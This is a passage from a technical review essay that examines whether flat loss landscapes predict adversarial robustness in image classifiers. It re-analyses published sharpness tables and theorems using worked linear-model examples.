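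The order of the networks in this table means little, because an arbitrary choice of scale can change the eigenvalue as much as training did. When a single network's weights are halved in one copy and doubled in another, the two copies' eigenvalues differ by a factor of nearly 16. Across the nine separately trained networks, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 15.

### The inequality in the measured values

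The same tables make it possible to test the inequality from the previous section, according to which clean-loss sharpness cannot exceed robust-loss sharpness plus the loss gap. The baseline has a clean loss of 0.75 and a robust loss of 3.91, so its gap is 3.16. Its average-case robust-loss sharpness is 1.22. The inequality therefore allows a clean-loss sharpness of up to

1.22 + 3.16 = 4.38

and the measured value is 0.21, about a twentieth of that.

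The reason is easier to see if we add the clean loss to both sides. The inequality then means only that the average clean loss after random weight changes cannot exceed the average robust loss after the same changes. For the baseline, these averages are 0.75 + 0.21 = 0.96 and 3.91 + 1.22 = 5.13. Their difference, 4.17, is the average gap at the changed weights, which is the term that the proof drops. The baseline's gap is large to begin with, and random changes to its weights increase it.

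The average-case inequality holds for all 74 networks, as it must. For 72 of them, the measured clean-loss sharpness is less than a fifth of the limit the inequality sets. The exceptions are again the two tightly clipped networks. With clipping at 0.005, the limit is 0.41 + 0.71 = 1.12 and the measured value is 0.74, about two thirds of the limit. In this network the gap shrinks from 0.71 to an average of 0.38 when the weights change, so the proof discards less than it does for the other networks.

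The limit on clean-loss sharpness is barely informative even for the most robust networks, which have the smallest gaps. For the network trained with extra unlabelled images, the limit is 0.32 + 0.61 = 0.93, which is higher than the sharpest clean loss in the collection, 0.74. The limit exceeds 0.74 for every network but one, which trained with random labels on half its images and has a limit of 0.63. Knowing a network's robust loss, gap and robust-loss sharpness therefore rules out almost none of the clean-loss sharpness values that occur in practice. The correlation between clean-loss sharpness and robustness, whether 0.27 or 0.5, must come mainly from how training shapes the two losses, because the inequality is too loose to enforce it.

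### The worst-case columns

The worst-case values in the same table appear to violate the inequality. For the baseline, Stutz and colleagues list a worst-case sharpness of 21.05 for clean loss and 6.49 for robust loss. Adding each sharpness to the corresponding loss at the original weights gives the loss at the worst point in the neighbourhood, which is 21.80 for clean loss but only 10.40 for robust loss.

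These values cannot both be the true maxima over the same neighbourhood, because the robust loss is never below the clean loss at the same weights. The same contradiction occurs in 69 of the 74 networks.

One possible explanation is that the search for the worst robust loss failed to find the worst weights. Another is that the two columns come from neighbourhoods of different sizes. This is plausible because Stutz and colleagues give a radius of ξ = 0.00075 for worst-case sharpness in the main paper, but say in the supplement that the table uses ξ = 0.003.

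The robust-loss column fits the radius given in the supplement. Plots of worst-case robust-loss sharpness end at about 0.4 for the smaller radius and at 7 for the larger one, so the baseline's 6.49 is possible only with the larger radius. The published correlation of 0.54 comes from a plot that ends at 0.5, so it was probably calculated with the smaller radius. Recalculating the correlation from the table gives 0.50, so the choice of radius hardly affects it.

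The clean-loss column doesn't fit either value. Stutz and colleagues report a worst-case clean-loss sharpness of 0.86 for the same baseline in their test of rescaling. The robust-loss value beside it, 6.48, matches the large table. Their plot of worst-case clean-loss sharpness at ξ = 0.003 ends at 4, far below 21.05. Using 0.86 removes the contradiction, because the worst clean loss becomes 1.61 and the worst robust loss stays above 10.

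This suggests that the clean-loss column is wrong or was computed over a larger neighbourhood, rather than that the robust search failed. We can't tell which from the published numbers. In either case, the column isn't evidence against the inequality, which is a theorem about the true maxima, and the column isn't reliable for comparing networks. The average-case columns look sound because they reproduce the published correlations of 0.85 and 0.27 almost exactly. The finding that worst-case clean-loss sharpness has no clear relationship with robustness is based on the plot rather than the doubtful column.

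Worst-case sharpness also varies a good deal between training runs. When Stutz and colleagues trained the baseline a second time, the worst-case sharpness of its robust loss was 5.1 instead of 6.49.

Two smaller irregularities in the supplement have little effect on the comparison between clean-loss and robust-loss sharpness. One clipped network has an average-case robust-loss sharpness of exactly 0, which is hard to believe when its clean loss rises by 0.32 under the same kind of change. The baseline, which has a robust loss of 3.91, supposedly uses a weight decay of 0.005, but the table has a separate entry for that setting with a robust loss of 2.44, so one of the two labels is probably a misprint.

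### Robust overfitting accounts for much of the spread

A more serious limit on these results is that most of the networks trained for too long. The baseline's robust loss on test images rose from 1.53 at the best point in training to 3.91 at the end. Rice and colleagues showed how much early stopping helps, so few people who care about robustness would now use the later weights.

Stutz and colleagues divide 19 selected methods into three groups by their robust error at the end of training. The average error is 54.3% for the best group, 58.7% for the middle one and 61.0% for the worst. With early stopping, the averages are 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, which puts the worst group less than a percentage point behind the best and ahead of the middle one. Much of the difference in robustness between the groups therefore comes from how badly each method overfits. Robust-loss sharpness follows overfitting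 closely, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.85.

It is less clear whether sharpness can rank networks by robustness when they have not overfitted. Stutz and colleagues also measured eight published models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all trained with early stopping. They took these as support for their result because, as a group, the eight were more robust and had flatter robust losses than their own networks. But within the group the relationship is reversed, with a correlation of −0.84 between robust loss and its average-case sharpness. The model with the lowest robust loss (1.02) has the highest sharpness (0.70), and the model with the highest robust loss (1.98) has the lowest (0.08).

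Eight models with different architectures are too few to establish the opposite rule. The flattest model is also unusual. Its clean loss is 1.84 although it misclassifies only 15% of clean images, so it must assign low probabilities even to its correct answers. A network with such low confidence on every input has a high loss that changes little however its weights change. Without this model, the correlation among the other seven is still −0.78. A strong correlation in a collection dominated by robust overfitting may not hold for the models people release.

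Even this limited check is impossible for clean-loss sharpness, because Stutz and colleagues don't list it for the eight published models or for the early-stopped versions of their own networks. They did find that average-case clean-loss sharpness tracked robust overfitting poorly during the baseline's training. If robust-loss sharpness gets most of its advantage from the overfitted networks, the two measures might perform more similarly among early-stopped networks, but the tables don't include the data needed to check this.

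### One dataset and one kind of network

All 74 networks share an architecture, a dataset and a type of attack, and some methods appear in up to five settings, so the networks provide less independent evidence than 74 unrelated models would. Including more or fewer clipped networks would have changed the correlation. The absolute robust errors are also not the lowest possible for this architecture. In a workshop version of the paper, Stutz and colleagues note that these errors may be slightly higher than in other work because of choices such as the seven-step training attack.

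Walter and colleagues later ran experiments across several architectures and datasets to test their own theory of when flatness limits the effect of an attack. This differs from correlating clean-loss sharpness with robustness over a large set of adversarially trained networks.

The collection also contains no ordinarily trained networks. Its robust errors range from 48.9% to 69.2%, whereas an ordinary network misclassifies nearly every attacked image. The correlations therefore measure how well sharpness ranks networks that are all at least partly robust. Clean-loss flatness could be better or worse at distinguishing a robust network from one with no robustness.

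## Why can the two be so weakly related?

Clean-loss sharpness and adversarial robustness are linked for a single image, but most of that link disappears when the measurement covers many images. A network starts by multiplying the image by its first-layer weights, so changing the image and changing those weights can have the same effect on everything that follows. In a simple network, every attack on a single image has an exact counterpart among the weight changes that sharpness measures. Across many images, the network's confidence affects clean-loss sharpness and robust loss in ways that have little to do with how many attacks succeed.

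### Turning an attack into a weight change

Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so it multiplies the whole image x by a matrix W in which every entry is a separate weight. An attack δ on the image changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx + Wδ, while a change ν to the weights changes it to Wx + νx. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) compare these two expressions in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, and argue informally that if the later layers tolerate one kind of disturbance, they should also tolerate the other.

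For a single image, the two can match exactly. Choose

ν = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

Because xᵀx = ‖x‖², multiplying ν by x gives Wδ, and therefore

(W + ν)x = W(x + δ)

The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the loss is the same. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this construction in a proof about how smoothly a network responds to its inputs.

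For example, let W have a single row, (3, 1), and let the image be x = (1, 2), so the output is 5. The attack δ = (0.1, −0.1) raises the output to 5.2. Here Wδ = 0.2 and ‖x‖² = 5, so ν = (0.04, 0.08). The new weights (3.04, 1.08) give the original image an output of 3.04 + 2.16 = 5.2.

The norm of ν is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, then

‖ν‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

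This factor is never larger than the layer's ordinary norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. So the weight change ν, as a fraction of the layer's norm, is at most as large as δ is as a fraction of the image's length. For example, if an attack moves an image by 6% of its length, ν is at most 6% of the layer's norm.

A relative neighbourhood with ξ = ‖δ‖/‖x‖, where δ is the longest allowed attack, therefore contains a counterpart for every allowed attack on x. It follows that

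loss gap on x ≤ worst-case clean-loss sharpness on x alone, at that ξ

This inequality lets an assessor infer robustness on an image from flatness. If the clean loss on one image is flat over a large enough neighbourhood, no allowed attack on that image can raise the loss much.

### Convolutional layers

The construction usually fails when the first layer is convolutional, as it is in most image classifiers, including ResNet-18. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, which are reused at 1,024 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. To imitate an attack, a single change to those 27 weights would have to reproduce the attack's effect on the filter's output at all 1,024 positions, and usually no such change exists.

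An extreme case is a network that multiplies two pixels by the same weight k and subtracts one result from the other. If the pixels are equal, the output is 0 for every k. An attacker can still change the output by altering one pixel, and no change to k can have that effect.

Ma and Ying include convolutional networks in their theory because a convolution can be written as one large matrix. But many entries of that matrix are copies of the same weight, while the proof treats each entry as free to change independently. The inequality therefore no longer guarantees a link between flatness and robustness, though there can still be one, because the weights of later layers may respond to whatever an attacker exploits.

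### One weight change for many images

Even in a fully connected network, the inequality applies to only one image at a time. In the small example, ν = (0.04, 0.08) imitates an attack on the image (1, 2) but has no effect on the image (2, −1), because 0.04 × 2 − 0.08 × 1 = 0. A different change, (0.08, −0.04), imitates a similar attack on the second image. The sum of the two changes imitates both attacks, but its norm is √2 times as large as that of either change alone.

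Robust loss lets the attacker choose a new δ for every image. Sharpness applies the same ν to all of them. In symbols, the loss gap is at most

average over images of [ max over ν of the rise in loss on that image ]

whereas worst-case sharpness is

max over ν of [ average over images of the rise in loss ]

Sharpness measures how much a single weight change can raise the average loss. It is never larger than the average rise when each example gets its own worst-case weight change, and it can be much smaller. For instance, a linear classifier might have a hundred examples at right angles to one another, each with length √2 and margin 4, and weights that can move a distance of 1. If each example had its own weight change, the logistic loss would rise by 0.0545 on average. The most harmful single change affects all hundred examples a little and raises the average loss by only 0.0027, a twentieth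 as much. A low sharpness value therefore doesn't show that the individual images are safe.

For one weight change ν to imitate attacks on n images at right angles to each other, its norm must be √n times larger than for a single image. Stutz and colleagues used one weight change for each batch of 128 images, for which the factor would be about 11. Real photographs aren't at right angles to each other, which can make it easier or harder for one change to work for all of them. If two nearly identical images have different labels, the attacks on them push the network in opposite directions, and only a very large ν could imitate both. Each output of a fully connected first layer has only 3,072 weights on a CIFAR-10 image, so in general one weight change can't match separate attacks on all 10,000 test images, however large it is.

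Average-case sharpness avoids this competition between images because it doesn't look for a single best ν. But it relies on random changes, which hardly ever point in a damaging direction. In a fully connected first layer with 3,072 inputs, a random change typically moves the output about 1/55 as far as the imitating change of the same length, and in an arbitrary direction.

Stutz and colleagues saw some evidence of this difference while training their baseline. Worst-case clean-loss sharpness rose as the network's robustness overfitted, even though it was measured without attacked images, whereas average-case clean-loss sharpness didn't follow the overfitting well. Within a single training run, damaging weight directions and damaging image changes seem to become more common together. Across all their networks, the worst-case measure no longer had this advantage over the average-case one.

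### The size of the neighbourhood

For the inequality to apply, ξ must be at least as large as the attack is relative to the image. On CIFAR-10, an attack that moves all 3,072 colour values by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean norm of

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

With colour values between 0 and 1, a typical image has a norm of about 30, and the attack's norm is about 6% of that. Stutz and colleagues subtracted the average colour and divided by the standard deviation before the first layer. This shrinks the image relative to the attack, whose norm is then roughly 12% of the image's.

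Their worst-case measurements used ξ = 0.00075 or 0.003, which is 0.075% or 0.3%. The larger is about a twentieth of 6%. The 6% is an upper limit, and an attack can need a smaller weight change if W stretches δ less than it could. But if W spread its weight evenly over 64 directions, the limit would fall to an eighth of that, or about 0.7%, which is still more than twice 0.3%.

Experimenters can't simply enlarge the neighbourhood. Stutz and colleagues found that at ξ = 0.005 the worst-case losses were already too high to compare models easily. All layers can change at once in these measurements, and their effects compound, so the loss rises steeply long before changes to the first layer are large enough to reproduce the effect of a full attack on the image.

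Even a larger radius wouldn't necessarily help, as the robust linear model A and the fragile model B show. Their inputs are all the same vector up to sign, so a single ν can imitate the attack on all of them as well as a separate ν for each could. The attack lowers B's margin by 8. The imitating weight change has norm 8/√2 = 5.66 and B's weights have norm 4, so ξ must be 5.66/4 = 1.41. In a neighbourhood of this size, the worst weight change takes B's margin from 4 to −4 and raises the clean loss by 4.00. B's loss gap is also 4.00, so the inequality holds with equality.

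But within the same neighbourhood, A's margin can also fall from 4 to −4, so its clean-loss sharpness is 4.00 too, although its loss gap is only 0.022. To do this through the input, an attacker would have to change the first feature by 2, from 1 to −1, when the limit is 0.2. The neighbourhood contains the equivalent of every allowed attack, but also of many that exceed the limit.

Flatness and robustness can be weakly related because the limits on weight changes and input changes have different shapes. The weight neighbourhood limits the Euclidean length of the change, while the attacker has a separate limit on each feature and so can combine small changes to a hundred features. If the attacker's limit were also on Euclidean length, A and B would be equally robust, since their weights have the same norm.

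Zhang and colleagues give another example of how differently input and weight perturbations can affect a model. Their inputs have one feature that usually equals the label and is hard to attack, and many weak features that lean towards the label by a small amount η. They measure how much a linear classifier relies on the first feature relative to the weak ones. Adversarial training that perturbs inputs by up to ε multiplies this reliance by η/(η − ε). SAM, which trains at adversarially perturbed weights, multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε² when its perturbation radius ε is small.

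With η = 0.1, an input limit of 0.01 increases the reliance by 11%. SAM needs a radius about forty times as large, roughly 0.41, to match this. The exact ratio depends on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary because this classifier uses only the sign of its score. More importantly, for small perturbations, the effect grows in proportion to ε for inputs but only to ε² for weights.

### Flatness and input gradients

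Ma and Ying prove that, under certain assumptions, a flat loss does limit how fast a network's output changes with its input. Their argument is the construction above for very small changes. Let f be the network's output, a single number, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to Wx, the first layer's output. By the chain rule,

gradient with respect to W = g xᵀ

gradient with respect to x = Wᵀg

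The norm of the first is ‖g‖‖x‖, and the norm of the second is at most ‖W‖₂‖g‖. Therefore

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖₂ / ‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖

The next step connects the weight gradient to the loss. Suppose the loss is the squared error ½(f − y)² and the network fits every training example exactly. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is then the average of the squared norm of f's gradient with respect to all the weights. This gives

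average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W‖₂² / smallest ‖x‖²) × sum of the Hessian eigenvalues

The sum of the eigenvalues determines average-case sharpness for small random changes with equal variance in every weight. Each image adds a non-negative amount to this sum, even if different images are sensitive to different weight changes.

Ma and Ying combine this with a reason why stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch of examples, finds flat minima. In one dimension, a gradient step with learning rate η on a loss of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that distance grows at every step and training can't settle there. The random choice of batches makes the limit on λ stricter. A high learning rate therefore rules out sharp minima and, through the inequality, limits the input gradients.

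In their experiments, the average weight gradient and the average input gradient were strongly correlated across trained networks. They tested a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, so the correlation can hold in practice even with weight sharing. But within each plot the networks differed only in learning rate or in batch size. Stutz and colleagues also varied the training objective, the data and the labels, which creates many more ways for flatness or robustness to change without the other.

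The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- **The first layer must not be too large.** Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the bound arbitrarily loose. Ma and Ying argue that ordinary training keeps the layers balanced, and in their FashionMNIST network the norm of the first layer rose only from 1.03 to 2.27.
- **The network must fit the examples exactly.** The baseline in the 2021 experiment has a clean loss of 0.02 on training images, which is close to an exact fit, but 0.75 on the test images used to measure sharpness.
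- **The weight gradient must not grow sharply nearby.** The inequality holds at the training images themselves. To extend it to attacked images, Ma and Ying turn the image change into a weight change and assume that the gradient stays moderate at the changed weights.

The resulting limit on the effect of an attack is very loose. Even with the smoothness constant set to 1, the simplest form of the theorem only guarantees that a CIFAR-10 attack of norm 1.74 changes the output by less than about nine million. This figure assumes 50,000 training images, a million weights, batches of 20, a learning rate of 0.1, a first-layer norm of 2 and an image norm of 30. Stronger stability assumptions reduce the limit a lot, but it still includes a factor of 55, the square root of the number of input values per image.

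A and B show that a tight bound wouldn't be enough either. Suppose both are trained with squared error to output 4y, and both fit this target exactly. For both, the Hessian eigenvalues sum to 2, the input gradient has norm 4, and the inequality holds with equality. Yet the attack moves A's output by 0.8 and B's by 8.

Squared error is the assumption that matters most for classifiers, because they usually train on cross-entropy. The factor p(1 − p) in the curvature of the cross-entropy goes to zero as p, the probability of the correct label, approaches 1. For B, the sum of the eigenvalues is only 0.035. Inserting it in the inequality would limit the squared input gradient of the score to 0.28, but the true value is 16. A flat cross-entropy loss can therefore mean that the network is sure of its answer, even if the score behind that answer is very sensitive to the input. (The factor also vanishes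 when the network is confidently wrong, so the loss can have little curvature around an adversarial example as well.)

### Confidence can flatten the clean loss

Multiplying all of B's weights by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its decisions. Every version of B in this table classifies all clean examples correctly and all attacked examples wrongly. The sharpness values are worst-case at ξ = 0.25.

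| B's weights multiplied by | Clean loss | Clean-loss sharpness | Robust loss | Robust-loss sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.059 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.116 | 2.13 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0545 | 4.02 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0053 | 8.00 | 3.12 |

Doubling the weights cuts the clean-loss sharpness to about a tenth and almost doubles the robust loss. The clean margin goes from 4 to 8. The worst weight change still removes about 35% of it, but the loss is close to zero at the remaining margin of 5.17. On attacked examples, the margin goes from −4 to −8, and the loss grows almost in proportion to the size of the negative margin.

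The relative neighbourhood doesn't correct for this, because it cancels a rescaling that leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, whereas doubling B's weights makes them more extreme.

For the robust model A, doubling the weights flattens the clean loss by exactly the same amount but lowers the robust loss from 0.040 to 0.002. Higher confidence raises the robust loss on images where the attack succeeds and lowers it on images where the attack fails. A real network has images of both kinds. The loss can't fall below zero on images where the attack fails, but it can grow without limit on images where the attack succeeds, so the latter tend to have the larger effect on the robust loss.

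In the table, clean-loss sharpness first rises and then falls as confidence grows. The clean loss is flat when a classifier is barely better than guessing, because its output hardly moves, and also when it is very confident, because its margin is large. B with its weights scaled to a tenth has nearly the same clean-loss sharpness as B with its original weights (0.059 and 0.0545), but their robust losses are 0.91 and 4.02.

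### Does confidence also explain the strong correlation?

In the table, robust loss and robust-loss sharpness rise together, although robust error is 100% in every row. On a misclassified example, the cross-entropy is nearly linear in the margin, so doubling the weights roughly doubles both the loss and its rise under a relative weight change. Networks that differed only in confidence would show a strong correlation between the two quantities, but that correlation could not be used to tell which network withstands more attacks.

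Something similar happened when Stutz and colleagues applied label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability of 1 − τ and to divide τ among the other classes. The sharpness values here are average-case values at ξ = 0.5:

| Label smoothing | Clean-loss sharpness | Robust-loss sharpness | Robust loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.21 | 1.22 | 3.91 | 62.8% |
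| τ = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 2.48 | 61.0% |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 2.26 | 62.4% |
| τ = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 2.12 | 61.2% |

The strongest smoothing nearly halved both robust loss and robust-loss sharpness, but it lowered robust error by only 1.6 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. Clean-loss sharpness rose slightly. B's values move in the same directions when its weights shrink from double to half their original size.

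The losses under AutoAttack, which stops once the label flips, support this reading. They are nearly equal, at 0.99 for the baseline and 1.02 for the network with τ = 0.3. The large difference under PGD (3.91 against 2.12) arises almost entirely after the attack has succeeded.

This probably affects much of the collection. Of the 74 networks, 40 have a robust loss above 2.3, and Stutz and colleagues found that in this range a lower loss mostly means less confidence on adversarial examples. Among the eight published models they measured, the one with unusually low confidence has by far the flattest robust loss, but its robust error of 45.8% is only the fourth lowest.

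But confidence can't be the whole explanation. Label noise, which replaces a share of the training labels with random ones, gives the network almost the same targets on average as label smoothing. With 30% label noise, robust-loss sharpness fell to 0.33, clean-loss sharpness to 0.15 and robust error to 56.2%. The network trained with label smoothing misclassified only 8% of attacked training images, a sign of heavy overfitting, while the one trained with label noise misclassified 30%. The network that overfitted less also had lower robust-loss sharpness, which target confidence alone wouldn't predict.

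The correlation drops from 0.85 with robust loss to 0.65 with robust error, which ignores confidence in wrong answers. The lower figure gives a rough idea of how much of the correlation remains without the effect of that confidence. Confidence probably explains part of the drop, but robust error is also noisy when measured on 1,000 images. Separating the two effects would require adjusting every network to the same confidence, for instance by rescaling its final scores, and then measuring sharpness again.

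## Do robust models have a flatter clean loss than ordinary ones?

Every network in the 2021 collection had gone through adversarial training, so the correlations there don't show whether clean-loss flatness can distinguish a robust network from an ordinary one. Researchers who have compared the two kinds disagree even about which is flatter, although distinguishing them should be the easier task because an ordinary network has almost no robustness. Much of the disagreement arises because most of these researchers measured the ordinary network on the clean loss and the adversarially trained one on the robust loss, so the loss differed as well as the network.

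### Clean loss before and after adversarial training

The oldest comparison is also the only one that uses the clean loss throughout. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained small networks in the ordinary way for 100 passes through the data, then added 5 passes of adversarial training on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or 10 on CIFAR-10. They tried five attacks in this second stage. On CIFAR-10, training against a ten-step attack with a limit of 0.02 (about 5/255) raised accuracy under that attack from 4.5% to 63.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.5% to 71.1%.

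Yao and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalues were noticeably smaller after adversarial training. They computed them on training images without adjusting for the scale of the weights. Feng and Paudice list this study among those that compute the Hessian on adversarial images, but Yao and colleagues describe the images as clean in a caption in their own paper, which is better evidence.

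The learning rate may account for part of the result. In the ordinary stage it started at 0.01 and halved every five passes, ending at about 0.00000002. The adversarial stage began again at 0.01. Larger steps can push a network out of sharp regions whatever images it trains on, and Yao and colleagues report no control run with ten more ordinary passes at 0.01. But they also tracked the largest eigenvalue during training for several batch sizes, and it stayed lower with adversarial training there too, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

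They also compared ordinary networks that differed only in batch size. These are results for one small CIFAR-10 network:

| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue, training images | Largest eigenvalue, test images | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 32.8 | 30.4% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 137.5 | 25.2% |
| 512 | 16.9 | 886 | 12.9% |
| 2,048 | 80.2 | 3,769 | 3.8% |

Sharper networks withstood fewer attacks, but each attack was a single gradient step, which is weak. Another ordinary network from the same paper kept 15.3% accuracy against one step and only 4.5% against ten. None of the networks in the table would count as robust by current standards.

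The two eigenvalue columns show that, for the same weights, the eigenvalue is roughly 50 to 100 times as large on test images as on training images. An ordinary network classifies nearly all its training images correctly and with high confidence, and the cross-entropy is almost flat there. On test images it makes more mistakes and is less confident. Anyone comparing eigenvalues from different studies first has to check which images each study used.

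Yao and colleagues themselves warned against reading too much into the pattern. They pointed out that for a linear model with squared error, the Hessian over the weights depends only on the inputs, and the Hessian over the inputs depends only on the weights. The Hessian over the weights therefore can't determine how sensitive this model is to its inputs.

### The same weights on a different loss

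Going from the clean loss to the robust loss changes the curvature even if nobody touches the weights. The robust linear Model A from the earlier example has a largest clean-loss eigenvalue of 0.035. Suppose we replace its example with the attacked version and hold that version fixed. The margin falls from 4 to 3.2, so the factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.0177 to 0.0376, while the squared length of the input falls from 2 to 1.64. The eigenvalue is now

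0.0376 × 1.64 = 0.062

which is 75% higher, for the same model. For the fragile Model B, the eigenvalue is 0.035 on both losses. The attack takes B's margin from 4 to −4, and B is exactly as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. On this measure, then, the robust model has the sharper robust loss.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of what happens to A. In logistic regression with fixed weights, if the classifier gets every example right even under the strongest attack considered, a larger perturbation limit makes the robust loss more curved in every direction. This is because a stronger attack leaves smaller margins, and the logistic loss is most curved at a margin of zero. As a simplification, the proof treats the norm of the weights as constant.

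They then trained separate networks with limits from 0 (ordinary training) to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on MNIST. The 20 largest eigenvalues of the robust loss's Hessian grew with the limit. They computed each network's Hessian on the loss it was trained with, so the comparison mixes the effect of different weights with the effect of a different loss. Model A shows that changing the loss alone can raise the curvature.

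Liu and colleagues report both raw and normalised eigenvalues, but their normalisation doesn't answer the rescaling objection because it doesn't correct for the size of the weights. They divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at randomly chosen weights, in case a higher perturbation limit produces bigger losses. On CIFAR-10 this average was 2.303 without an attack and 2.307 at 8/255, so dividing by it barely changed how the eigenvalues compared.

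### When the attack follows the weights

A Hessian computed with the attacked inputs held fixed leaves out part of the robust loss. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). The attacker does the most damage by increasing the input to 1 + ε if θ is positive, and by decreasing it to 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope of the robust loss therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ rises through zero, which is a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε = 0.6.

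The robust loss has a kink at that point, which gets sharper as the limit increases. But a Hessian computed with fixed inputs is finite on either side of the kink and doesn't show the jump in slope.

Something similar happens in real networks. Liu and colleagues moved a network's weights a short distance in two opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two resulting networks. When the direction was random, the attacks were almost the same and robust error didn't change. Along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the attacks differed greatly and robust error rose sharply. So the attack also changes in the directions where the robust loss is sharpest. This doesn't happen with the clean loss, which is computed without attacks.

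### The theorem for logistic regression

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, let the attack follow the weights in their proof. Their model is the same kind of linear classifier as A and B, but the attacker's limit ε is on the Euclidean length of the change. The worst attack then moves the input straight against the weights, and the robust loss on one example is

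ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖))

Write s for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the attacked example, and v for the vector yx − εw/‖w‖. The gradient with respect to the weights is −s v, and the Hessian is

s (ε/‖w‖)(I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²) + s(1 − s) vvᵀ

The first term exists only because the attack turns as the weights turn. The second is what remains when the attacked input stays fixed.

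The theorem assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero on each example separately. Yamada and colleagues satisfy this by setting v = 0, which means yx = εw/‖w‖. The second term of the Hessian vanishes. The margin of the attacked example becomes ε‖w‖ − ε‖w‖ = 0, so s is one half, and the Hessian reduces to

(ε / 2‖w‖)(I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²)

Its eigenvalue is zero along w and ε/(2‖w‖) in every other direction. If two models' weights have the same norm, their nonzero eigenvalues are therefore proportional to ε. With a norm of 4, for example, they are 0.025 at ε = 0.2 and 0.05 at ε = 0.4.

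The algebra is right, but the assumption that yx = εw/‖w‖ for every example is very odd. It makes all the examples the same point, up to the sign of the label, at a distance of exactly ε from the origin. The attacker can therefore move every example to the origin, where the model gives both labels a probability of one half and does no better than guessing. Because every example must have length ε, the same data can't satisfy the assumption for two values of ε, so the theorem doesn't compare two models that could be trained on the same examples.

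The gradient can also vanish in a second way, which is closer to what happens in practice. If the data can be separated with a margin, s goes to zero as the weights grow. Both terms of the Hessian contain s, so the curvature also goes to zero, whatever the value of ε. Yamada and colleagues assume the gradient vanishes this way in a companion theorem about training on random noise, and conclude that random noise leaves the loss flat. Much of the contrast between their two theorems comes from this choice.

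Their experiments are better evidence than the proof. They trained logistic regression to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with ε. At ε = 1, the largest Euclidean limit, the model still classified 99.5% of attacked training images correctly, whereas the model in the theorem guesses at random. The eigenvalues more likely grew because a stronger attack leaves smaller margins.

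They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and plotted the robust loss along a random direction in weight space. They scaled the direction to match the size of each filter, which removes most of the rescaling problem. The loss rose more steeply for networks trained with larger perturbation limits. This is stronger evidence than raw eigenvalues would be, but it is about the robust loss rather than the clean loss.

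### Curvature during training

When flatness is measured can matter as much as the choice of loss. In the 2026 version of *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang tracked the largest eigenvalues over 200 passes of training a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 passes and to 0.001 after 150.

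Under adversarial training, the eigenvalues stayed small until the first cut. They then grew about fourfold by pass 150 and kept growing after the second cut, while robust accuracy on test images fell. In the ordinary network, the eigenvalues also rose after the first cut but dropped almost to zero after the second. By the end, the adversarially trained network was much sharper than the ordinary one, though again each network's eigenvalues came from its own training loss.

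Xu and Zhang explain the timing with a stability limit on curvature. The limit is 2/η for plain gradient descent with step size η, and momentum κ raises it to 2(1 + κ)/η. They used κ = 0.9, so the limit was 38 at first, 380 after the first cut in step size and 3,800 after the second, and each cut let the network enter sharper regions than before.

This explains why the eigenvalues could rise, but not why they fell in the ordinary network. Xu and Zhang attribute the fall to the noise in SGD, which favours flat regions. A simpler explanation is that the cross-entropy flattens once a network gives the right answer a probability close to 1 on every training image. Adversarial training rarely reaches that point. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yamada and colleagues, the ordinary network classified 99% of its training images correctly, while the network adversarially trained with a perturbation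 limit of 8/255 classified 64% of its attacked training images correctly.

The scale of the weights may also contribute, because these eigenvalues are not normalised and weight decay shrinks the weights throughout training. Halving the weights in the 2021 baseline raised its largest eigenvalue fourfold, the same increase as occurred during training between passes 100 and 150.

Xu and Zhang go further and propose that a sufficiently low robust loss requires some large eigenvalues. They argue that a robust network has to rely on a limited set of features that survive attack, so the gradients of different images line up and curvature accumulates in a few directions. Their proposal may describe deep networks, but it can't hold for every classifier. Doubling Model A's weights cuts its robust loss from 0.040 to 0.002, and the largest eigenvalue also falls, from 0.062 to 0.003, when the attacked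 input is held fixed, as Xu and Zhang hold it.

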